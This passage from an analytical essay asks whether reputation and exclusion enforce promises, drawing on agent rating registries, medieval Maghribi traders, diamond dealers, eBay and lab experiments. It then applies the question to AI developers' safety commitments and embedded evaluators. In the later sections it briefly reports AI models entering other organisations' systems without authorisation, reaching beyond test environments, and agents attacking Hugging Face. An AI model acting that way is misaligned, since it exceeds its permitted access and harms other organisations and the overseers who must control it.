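| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Names are cheap in this system, since a single transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents. Good records are cheap too. The only rule against self-praise stops an agent's owner or operator from rating it, and either can avoid this by opening another account. On each blockchain, one top rating lifts the median rated agent above a score of 90 out of 100. On Base that rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent with traced payments had received $0.70. The entry cost f is therefore far below what a cheat could hope to gain.

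Destroying a good record is just as easy, because the registry calculates a simple average and accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring its score to zero.

The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain than those for cost. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from a common source. Unrelated people can share a source, so this doesn't prove fraud. But the largest groups also gave agent after agent the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent judgment. Among agents that also had other feedback, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

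The registries have made it easy to publish a record, but nobody has yet shown that a bad one loses an agent business. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether manipulated scores had led to financial losses, and most of the registered agents offer no service that a partner could refuse.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified payment or task, replacing the average with a median, and limiting the influence of accounts that share a source of funds. They also suggest that reviewers put down a stake, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed the rating. These changes would make false praise more expensive, but a buyer still could not judge from a score how much it is safe to risk. *AgentValve* makes this objection to any single global score. An agent might earn an excellent rating on purchases of a few cents, and a buyer that relied on the rating alone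 could then trust the agent with any sum.

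## Has exclusion kept promises among people without courts?

In the eleventh century, a merchant in Egypt who wanted to sell pepper in Sicily might send it to an agent there. The agent could run off with the pepper, or report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant was too far away to check. In 1989, Avner Greif argued in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* that one group of merchants dealt with this problem through reputation.

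### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribis were Jewish traders with roots in North Africa who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean. Hundreds of their letters survived in the Geniza, a store of discarded documents in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. In Greif's account, the traders formed a coalition whose members mostly hired one another as agents, reported on one another's conduct by letter, and refused to hire an agent who had cheated any of them. An agent who cheated one merchant therefore risked losing the business of the whole group.

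Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains why a merchant would refuse an agent who had cheated somebody else. If merchants expect each other to shun a known cheat, the cheat has less to lose by cheating again, so a merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 10 and has a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 per season. Each season there is an even chance that he and his client will part for reasons unrelated to his conduct. An agent in good standing can find another client at once, so a commission of about 1.1 a season is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat has only his present client to lose and would need about 12.2, which is more than the goods are worth.

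A merchant can follow this reasoning without thinking the cheat has a worse character than other agents, and nobody has to punish merchants who hire him. But the reasoning holds only if merchants expect one another to refuse to hire the cheat. If they expect only the victim's close associates to refuse, the rest have no reason to turn him away. Greif thinks this was true of the merchants of twelfth-century Genoa, who relied more on courts.

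Greif's best example is Abun ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem whom others accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abun complained to a former associate that nobody had been repudiated as much as he had, and that the associate was ashamed to receive his letters. In another letter he wrote that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abun cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. So people who had lost nothing in the alleged embezzlement did avoid him, though he may have been innocent.

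In another dispute, Yaqub, a merchant in Fustat, accused Yahya, a trader in Tunisia, of failing to send on the proceeds of a sale. People who owed Yahya money then withheld it. This was harsher than exclusion, because they kept what was his as well as being able to decline new business. A trader with money out on loan therefore had more to lose from a bad name. The head of the North African Jewish community reassured Yahya that people remembered Yaqub behaving this way before. Vanderschraaf's simulated Humeans never took the accuser's record into account.

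Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject Greif's account. They argue that the traders used the legal system to enforce agency agreements, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts informally, but they say it was not exclusive and had no clearly defined membership. They think Abun's accusers spoke in a court of law, and that Yahya's debtors were responding to a legal document about his father's estate.

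Greif replies that the word translated as "court" in Abun's letter is *majlis*, which could mean any hall or courtyard where people gathered. He argues that the legal document in Yahya's case concerned the same agency dispute, and that Yaqub had already appealed to the court several times without getting his money. Yaqub then threatened to make Yahya's conduct known to Jewish communities "in east and west". The threat is good evidence for Greif because it shows that a frustrated creditor thought exposure would work. But Yaqub made it in an appeal to a court, so he evidently hadn't given up on the law.

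The two sides also disagree about how common lawsuits were. Greif says the secondary works Edwards and Ogilvie cite contain only four disputes over agency in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving papers are too selective a sample to measure how much legal enforcement mattered. The objection is reasonable, but the same selectiveness makes it hard for them to show that legal enforcement was widespread.

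Greif adds indirect evidence to the cases. If agents stayed honest to protect their standing in the group, the Maghribi traders should rarely have hired outsiders, who had no such standing. In his sample, 2 per cent of agents were Muslims. In Genoa between 1155 and 1164, non-Genoese sent or carried at least 18.3 per cent of the value that went abroad through agents. Greif also estimates that about 15 per cent of the content of the Maghribi letters concerns other traders' behaviour, whereas a large archive of Genoese business letters contains no letter that reveals a deal to outsiders.

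These comparisons are suggestive but uneven, because one measures a share of agents and another a share of value, and the Genoese letters date from the sixteenth century. Traders who preferred to work with people of their own faith would also have hired few Muslims. Greif answers that Jews and Muslims often did other kinds of business together, so prejudice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

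The two sides disagree less than the tone of their dispute suggests. Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts, and Edwards and Ogilvie accept that reputation mattered beyond the two parties to a deal. The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein, in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, treats the traders as a network of linked clusters and argues that the critics' facts do not undermine Greif's central insight. The letters show that third parties sometimes shunned an accused agent, but a handful of disputes cannot establish how often they did so or whether agents would have stayed honest without courts.

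### Diamonds on credit

Diamond dealers often hand over stones before they receive payment. A stone is easy to hide and carry abroad, so a buyer who wants to disappear with it has a good chance of succeeding. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how the industry nevertheless settles its disputes largely through arbitrators within the trade instead of the courts. If a dealer doesn't pay what he owes, the exchange posts a notice for other dealers to see, and he can lose access to the trading floor.

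This resembles the law-merchant model, in which a trader who loses a case can keep his good name by paying. The exchange also has an advantage over a district of farmers who each decide separately whether to deal with a cheat. It controls the floor, so it can keep him away from all the dealers there at once, much as Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe could keep a shirker away from the lake.

Exclusion from the trade may still be too weak for the largest deals. Suppose a dealer earns $100,000 a year more in diamonds than he could elsewhere. With an annual discount factor δ of 0.9, those extra future earnings are worth $900,000 today. He should return a parcel of stones worth $500,000, but he would gain by vanishing with one worth $1 million.

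Family and religious ties can deter cheating when the threat of losing future trade is not enough. Many dealers have come from close Jewish communities, where a man who absconded would lose much more than his business. Even a dealer about to retire has a reason to protect the family name if his children will trade on it. This reliance on family ties also makes the trade hard to enter for someone whose family nobody knows.

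The dealers can also rely on courts, which will generally enforce an arbitrator's award. Since the people who respect the posted notices also share family ties and a community, it is difficult to say how much of the dealers' honesty comes from the notices.

### Strangers on eBay

Buyers in eBay auctions usually have no family or religious tie to the seller, but they can see the feedback that earlier buyers left. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues tested what this record was worth to a seller. An established dealer with an excellent reputation sold matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards, one lot in each pair under his usual name and the other under a new name. Buyers were willing to pay more for the lots under his usual name, and the difference was 8.1 per cent of the selling price.

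On a lot that sells for $20, the difference is $1.62. This is a real-world measure of the dues newcomers pay where names are easy to replace, and it looks small. A seller who takes a buyer's money and keeps the goods gains roughly the price of one sale. If he then starts again under a new name, he must sell at least thirteen similar lots at the newcomer's discount before he has lost as much as he gained. If he can become established sooner than that, the discount alone won't deter him.

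The experiment compared a long record with no record, so it did not test how buyers treat a known cheat. A second experiment came closer by comparing new seller names with and without negative feedback. In the 2003 working paper, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues report that one or two negative ratings had no effect on price, which surprised them because these sellers had few positive ratings to offset them. Perhaps buyers already distrusted new sellers so much that a complaint made little difference. Either way, the complaints did not drive away enough buyers to make a cheat regret his breach. The test was also narrow because it covered only one dealer's postcards, and buyers may read the record more carefully before they spend thousands of dollars.

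Ratings can also make sellers look more reliable than they are. When buyers and sellers could rate each other, a cheated buyer had a reason to keep quiet, as Ali and Miller explain in their work on markets. If only one dissatisfied buyer in five complains and the others leave praise, a seller who fails in 5 per cent of sales will show 99 per cent positive feedback. Buyers will then struggle to distinguish him from a seller who fails in 1 per cent of sales and shows 99.8 per cent.

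### Excluding people in the laboratory

An experiment can show what the same people would do without the threat of exclusion, which historical cases can't. In *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014) had 216 people play in groups of four, in nine laboratory sessions of 24 people. In each round, every player received 10 points, worth 2.5 cents each, and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund doubled and the group shared it equally, so a player got back only half of each point they put in, although the group as a whole gained.

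Everyone played three versions of this game for six rounds each. Within each version, players kept the same code letter but never met the same partner twice. In the basic version, they could only contribute. In the gossip version, each player could also send a note about one current partner to that person's next group. In the third version, the people who received the notes could also vote to exclude a player before playing, and two votes excluded that player for the round.

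| Version | Average contribution in round 1 (out of 10) | Average total over six rounds (out of 60) | Trend over the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.9 | 17.5 | Fell |
| Gossip | 6.0 | 29.8 | Fell |
| Gossip and exclusion | 6.8 | 42.9 | Rose |

The totals count an excluded player's contribution as zero, so leaving out the lowest contributors did not inflate the third version's advantage. Contributions were higher even in the first round, before anyone had a record, so the prospect of exclusion had some effect by itself. Players used about four in five of their chances to gossip, and they wrote mostly about people who had given less than the rest of their group. Groups were more likely to exclude a player when the notes about him were more negative, and no group excluded its top contributor.

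Players voted this way even though they had little to gain from it. When a group excluded someone, the fund grew by only half instead of doubling. Suppose three players put in 10 points each and the fourth puts in nothing. The three get 15 each whether they keep him or not. If he puts in 4 instead, they get 17 each with him and 15 without him. Excluding anyone but a complete free-rider therefore reduced the other players' earnings for the round, unless it encouraged them to give more. They would never meet him again, so they would not benefit if exclusion reformed him. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe needed members with a slight taste for expelling people who deserve it, and many of these players seem to have had that taste.

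Most excluded players gave more after they returned. They gave 2.86 points more in the round after their exclusion than in the round before it, while players who had not been excluded gave 0.26 more. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because many of the others were already giving a lot and had less room to increase. Players who returned in the third round still gave significantly less than the rest. The gap was not statistically significant in later rounds, though it narrowly missed significance in the sixth. Players who gave less than half their points in the first round averaged 2.67 points in that round and 7.84 by the sixth.

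Exclusion lowered earnings at first, because smaller groups produced less. Individual earnings did not become highest in the third version until the fifth round, and group earnings did not until the sixth. The penalty was also harsher than a refusal to deal. An excluded player earned nothing that round, not even the 10 points he could otherwise have kept, whereas a farmer whom nobody will help still has his own field.

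Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016), in *Gossip Versus Punishment*, studied the effects of gossip when players could not exclude one another. They recruited 265 people online to play four rounds of a similar game, with new partners each round. Some could send notes about their partners, some could give up 1 point to take 3 away from another player, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

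People who could gossip contributed 7.4 points per round and those who could not contributed 6.4, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Those who could gossip earned about 64 points over the four rounds, compared with 56 for those who could not. The option to punish did not significantly raise contributions overall, and it cut earnings from 65 to 55 because each fine took points from both players. Experimenters sometimes stood in for participants who dropped out, which may have added noise.

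Everyone then played two rounds of a trust game without gossip or punishment. One player could send points to another, the points tripled on the way, and the receiver decided how many to return. People who had been able to gossip earlier sent 7.9 points out of 10, compared with 6.4 for those who had not, and returned 40 per cent of what they received, compared with 32 per cent. They no longer had a reputation at stake, so fear of exclusion can't explain the difference. Perhaps the earlier rounds had led them to expect better of strangers.

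Both experiments were unusually favourable to gossip, because players never met the same partner again and gained nothing by lying about one. Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma (2022), in *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*, object that earlier studies ignored gossip that was not pro-socially motivated, and often compared gossip with having no reputation system at all. In their own experiment, gossip mostly reduced cooperation, so a district where people use rumours to get ahead may do much worse than the groups in the first two experiments.

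### When exclusion provokes more misconduct

Some experiments have found that people become less helpful after others exclude them. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that excluded people are tempted to retaliate but will conform if they would lose too much by retaliating. The players in their experiment had a strong reason to conform, since further exclusion meant earning nothing.

Employees can shun a dishonest colleague, but they usually can't dismiss him, so he stays in a position to do harm and has less goodwill to lose. *The Dark(er) Side of Ostracizing Wrongdoers* (Meral, Heerdink and van Kleef, 2025) reviews research on this problem in workplaces and argues that shunning can start a cycle in which the offender behaves worse and colleagues shun him more.

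Greif's reasoning about agents raises the same worry without relying on anger. A known cheat has nobody to exploit if all the merchants refuse to deal with him, but if only some refuse, he becomes less reliable for the rest.

Meral and colleagues contrast workplaces with small communities whose members depend heavily on one another. In rural Japan, a village could punish theft or refusal to share communal work by cutting most ties with the offender's whole household, a practice called *mura-hachibu*. The Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa used ostracism to bring offenders back into the group, and excluded them entirely only if they persisted. This is close to the theoretical ideal, because an offender who can return still has something to lose.

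A group can also exclude people for behaving well. Meral and colleagues note that coworkers may ostracise a whistleblower in a corrupt organisation, because the group's own norms determine what counts as an offence. Exclusion can then keep people loyal to an arrangement that harms everyone else, as with the custom that employers dared not abandon in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model.

### What stood behind the refusal

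The table checks the four main cases against the conditions that exclusion needs, and lists what else supported cooperation in each.

| | Valuable future dealings | News of a breach | Refusal by others | Lasting identity | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghribi traders | Yes | Letters | In some known disputes | Yes, through name, family and home town | Courts, communal leaders, kinship |
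| Diamond dealers | Yes, often across generations | Arbitration and posted notices | The exchange can close its floor | Yes, through membership and family | Courts, kinship, religion |
| eBay sellers | For regular sellers | Public feedback, with gaps | Weak in the postcard experiment | No, new names were easy to create | The platform and ordinary law |
| Laboratory groups | Until the last round | Notes from earlier partners | Yes, by vote | Yes, within each game | Software that carried out the vote |

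eBay had the most public record of the four and the weakest evidence of refusal, so publishing a record does not ensure that anyone acts on it. The laboratory groups come closest to showing that exclusion can work without courts, kinship or religion. Even there, the players did not have to maintain a boycott by themselves, because the software shut out anyone who received two votes.

In the two older trades, exclusion worked alongside other institutions, which helped partly in ways that had little to do with force. Greif points out that the Maghribis' courts publicized misconduct, helped define cheating, registered agreements and confirmed that people had complied. Distant merchants needed that information to know whom to refuse to deal with, even when no judge could make an agent in another country pay.

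## Do broken commitments shut an AI developer out of later agreements?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made public promises about safety, most of which no law requires them to keep. These companies are few and well known, and they expect to keep dealing with one another and with the same governments. Medieval merchants relied on much the same conditions. An AI developer that breaks its word should therefore be easier to exclude than an eBay seller, provided others can tell when it has done so.

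### Four things people call a broken promise

If the early farmer accepts his neighbour's help and never returns it, he has breached their agreement. If he comes two days late, he has missed a deadline, which may matter little or may ruin her crop. If he announces in spring that he will no longer exchange labour, he has revised his policy openly, and she can still look for help elsewhere. If he only ever promised to be a good neighbour, his promise was too vague to test.

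A prospective partner should draw different conclusions from a breach, a delay, an open revision and a vague promise. A breach suggests that a developer will take the benefit of an agreement without doing its part. A delay suggests poor organisation or a low priority, though a long enough delay amounts to a breach. An open revision suggests that the developer keeps its promises only while they suit it, but also that it gives notice when it changes them. That notice is much less useful if others have already acted on the promise. A partner can learn very little from a vague promise, except perhaps that the developer preferred not to commit to anything specific.

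The other party to a developer's promise is often hard to identify. A company that makes a pledge to a government or to the public may get goodwill in return, and perhaps less pressure for regulation, but seldom a specific service. So there is usually no one like the cheated farmer, who knows exactly what she is owed and has a reason to complain.

One disputed case is OpenAI's pledge to devote at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety. Jan Leike, a former safety researcher at the company, said it had not kept the pledge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, reaffirmed the pledge in 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. That doesn't show that the company has kept it, but outsiders can't confirm Leike's claim either, because they can't see how OpenAI allocates its computing resources.

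### How far did developers keep their early promises?

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do.

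On the first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, 2024). It found more testing and watermarking but no meaningful transparency. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who reviewed the answers, said it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these steps anyway. If a company does only what it would have done without promising, its record gives little evidence of how it behaves when keeping a promise is against its interests.

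Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, made the most thorough check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed in 76 per cent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

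These scores measure public evidence of compliance, so a zero doesn't prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report to the public, and a company could have kept the other seven without publishing anything. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, where full disclosure might help a thief. If six companies in ten protected their weights well and half of those published enough to prove it, a company that had published nothing would still have a 43 per cent chance of protecting them well. Its silence is a reason for some doubt, but hardly enough to exclude it from later agreements.

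A high score can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Other promises were so vague that the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues question whether commitments this general mean anything.

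According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Each also promised to publish a framework explaining how it would do this. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives the deadline as the Paris summit of February 2025.

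By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published no framework. After nine months, this came close to a breach and was more serious than missing the deadline by a few weeks. Anyone outside a company could check whether it had published one.

The promise not to build a model that is too dangerous is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold. A developer that never finds its models above the threshold never has to stop. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The frameworks scored low, and their wording was often too vague to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be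 natural in such a young field. The twelve companies did publish frameworks, which was the testable part of the Seoul commitments, but those documents leave the more important part largely untestable.

### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the earliest of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy linked more capable models to stronger safeguards, and Anthropic pledged in it to pause development if it lacked adequate ones. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic's page on the policy describes it as a comprehensive rewrite built around plans for safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

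In the terms used above, this was an openly announced revision. According to Semafor's headline, its purpose was to avoid a slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the wider reasoning in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a company that refuses to build the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

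There is also a case for revising such policies often. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company tests and improves as it learns. He suggests that critics focus less on rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions. A partner who accepts this should not treat every change as bad faith. The argument is stronger for a change that corrects a mistaken test than for one that removes the most expensive obligation.

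The newsletter Transformer titled its February article on the subject *The end of voluntary pauses*. The main objection to the new condition is that it releases the company when a pledge would matter most. A developer that is well ahead loses little by pausing, but the revised policy no longer requires a pause in a close race, when the developer could lose its position by pausing.

Hobbes would have recognised the excuse, since a developer in a close race has no assurance that its rivals will pause too. On this view, Anthropic was imprudent to make the old pledge and, in a sense, justified in withdrawing it. But Anthropic had not made the pledge conditional on its rivals pausing, and people may have relied on it when they chose to work there or argued for lighter regulation.

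The revision is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which contain no exception for a developer with a close rival. Rewriting its own policy doesn't release a company from a promise it made to others. Anthropic would breach the commitments only if it kept developing a model whose risks it could not bring below its thresholds, and because it sets those thresholds itself, outsiders might never learn of the breach.

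### Pledges to let outsiders in

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a remedy for this lack of information. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did. Altman said OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

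The two companies have since acted rather differently. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-level access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz compares those agreements with Altman's pledge in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

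| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff, with office space and company hardware | Short pilots, including six people from Apollo Research for four months and a six-week project by Transluce |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, data and staff for each project, but not the company's internal chat |
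| Checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments | Part of the role Anthropic promised | Not among the tasks, according to Mowshowitz |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can challenge redactions in public | OpenAI can ask for confidential material to come out, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

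Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's agreements are worthwhile but do not fulfil Altman's pledge. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed regard them as a retreat from the pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects longer engagements later. Altman had given no date for fulfilling the pledge, so it seems too early to say that OpenAI has broken it. But if the later phases don't bring employee-like access, the lack of a date will do little to excuse OpenAI.

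The dismissals may matter more than the terms. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), OpenAI said the three had violated its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputed. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, so evaluators will have to depend more on what the company chooses to show.

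Anthropic has come closer to keeping its pledge, with some reservations. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that it reserves the right to approve reports by firms new to this work. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, works under that restriction.

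Accenture was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. The merchants in Milgrom and colleagues' model paid their judge a fee, but neither party to a dispute was his business partner.

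### Who was admitted to the White House accord?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

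The scores for the 2023 commitments offer a rough test of whether a good record helped a company to get in.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Signed the 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes |
| Apple | 13% | No |
| xAI | Did not take part | Yes |

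Three of the four highest-scoring companies signed, but Microsoft and Amazon did not. Nvidia signed with a lower score, and xAI signed without one. A company's importance to the development of advanced AI seems to explain who signed better than its compliance does, but the table does not show whether the companies that didn't sign were invited.

Recent misconduct by their models didn't keep companies out of a later accord either. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. These incidents were not necessarily broken promises, but a cautious partner would ask about them. All three companies signed the accord, which commits them to prevent such incidents.

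Perhaps their records were a reason to include them. A lender gains by turning away borrowers who are unlikely to repay, but an agreement to make AI safer does the most good if it binds the developers most likely to cause harm. If the White House had admitted only companies with spotless records, the accord would have left out three of the developers that most needed restraining.

Infosecurity Magazine's account doesn't mention any test of past conduct or any company that the White House turned away. This is weak evidence about exclusion in general, because a host can leave a company uninvited without giving a reason. It is unclear whether an industry body or an information-sharing scheme has ever refused a developer because of its record. Anthropic's case is clearer, because in the nine months after it withdrew its pledge to pause, it signed the accord, METR agreed to work inside the company,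 and OpenAI publicly matched Anthropic's new pledge.

### Could developers exclude one of their own?

A developer can't easily abandon its name, because its staff, customers and supply contracts are tied to it. But the individuals who made its promises can leave, and the company's record is then a weaker guide to its future conduct. Within a year of the 2023 commitments, the founder of Inflection had left to lead AI work at Microsoft, and Inflection declined to tell MIT Technology Review what it had done to keep its promises.

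The leading developers also work together in ways that any of them could refuse to continue. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Each relaxed some of its safeguards for the tests, which it would be less willing to do for a rival it distrusted.

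A developer could also be excluded from sharing reports of dangerous incidents. Suppose six developers each file one report a month, and every report is equally valuable to each of the other members. If they exclude one developer, it loses five reports a month, while each of the others loses only one. Exclusion therefore hurts the developer that broke the rules much more than it hurts any one of the others.

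The same isn't true of an agreement to slow development. It needs every leading developer, so the others can't shut one out without giving up most of what they wanted. Like the farmer behind the levee, an excluded developer still benefits from its rivals' restraint, since a slower race is safer for everyone. Unlike him, it can also use the time to overtake them. And because the first company to build a much more powerful system might win more than all its later cooperation is worth, even certain exclusion might not deter it. Anthropic speaks of a potential market of $30 trillion, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

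Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has kept its word. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, the accompanying documents mentioned no safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the company may have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek was not one of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, so it broke no promise made there. But the article warns that such silence strengthens the argument for American companies to cut corners too. Corner-cutting would then spread from one developer to another, as defection does in Kandori's model.

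In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, a breach that gained 1 was worthwhile only if the chance of others noticing it was below one in nine. A developer that quietly skips a safety test may well expect its chance of being noticed to be lower than that. Evaluators inside the company could make discovery much more likely. They don't need the power to punish anyone, but their report has to reach people who are willing to refuse the developer something.

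### Reputation or law?

Amodei thinks such people exist and their effect is strong. In the second essay he describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to look responsible. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because of a particular practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says that once a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

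Researchers refusing job offers is a more promising form of exclusion than a boycott by rival developers. A sought-after researcher with several offers gives up little by refusing one, and she can do so without waiting for anyone else. But Amodei has an obvious interest in the claim and gives no figures for it. His examples also concern people attracted by a good practice, not people refusing a company because it broke a promise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters. He also objects that a company which must stay near the front to set an example speeds up the race it wants to make safer.

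Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investors are likely to produce the worst outcomes, and that regulation can change which uses of the technology are profitable. He points out that Anthropic is winning this race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His argument applies even if Amodei is sincere, because investors and competition would still push the company to move faster.

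Trump, by contrast, called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei wants legislation as well as voluntary action. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes his first essay, in which he wrote that laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. In his second essay, he proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He would have less reason to ask for these laws if reputation were enough to make developers keep their commitments.

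Law has an advantage over exclusion when a developer stands to gain a lot by breaking a commitment. Exclusion can take away only the developer's future dealings, while a court can fine it in proportion to its gain or order it to stop. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face that summer. The court has yet to test these allegations, but the suit shows that a state can pursue a developer even when everyone else still wants to deal with it.

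Officials, like a boycotting partner, would need evidence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, explains how hard it is to make test results informative beyond the test setting. A law that requires safe models will not help much if nobody can measure safety, and one that requires companies to follow their own frameworks will be vague wherever those frameworks are. Karnofsky also warns that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress. Wang and colleagues think it is too early to say from experience whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

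### Making the record easier to use

The easiest improvement is to write promises that somebody can test. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. Commitments should also fit the companies that make them, since a promise to protect model weights means little from a company that mostly doesn't develop models. If a developer promised to give six named evaluators access by 1 December and to publish their findings within a month, it could still miss those deadlines or break the promise, but it could hardly dispute what it had promised.

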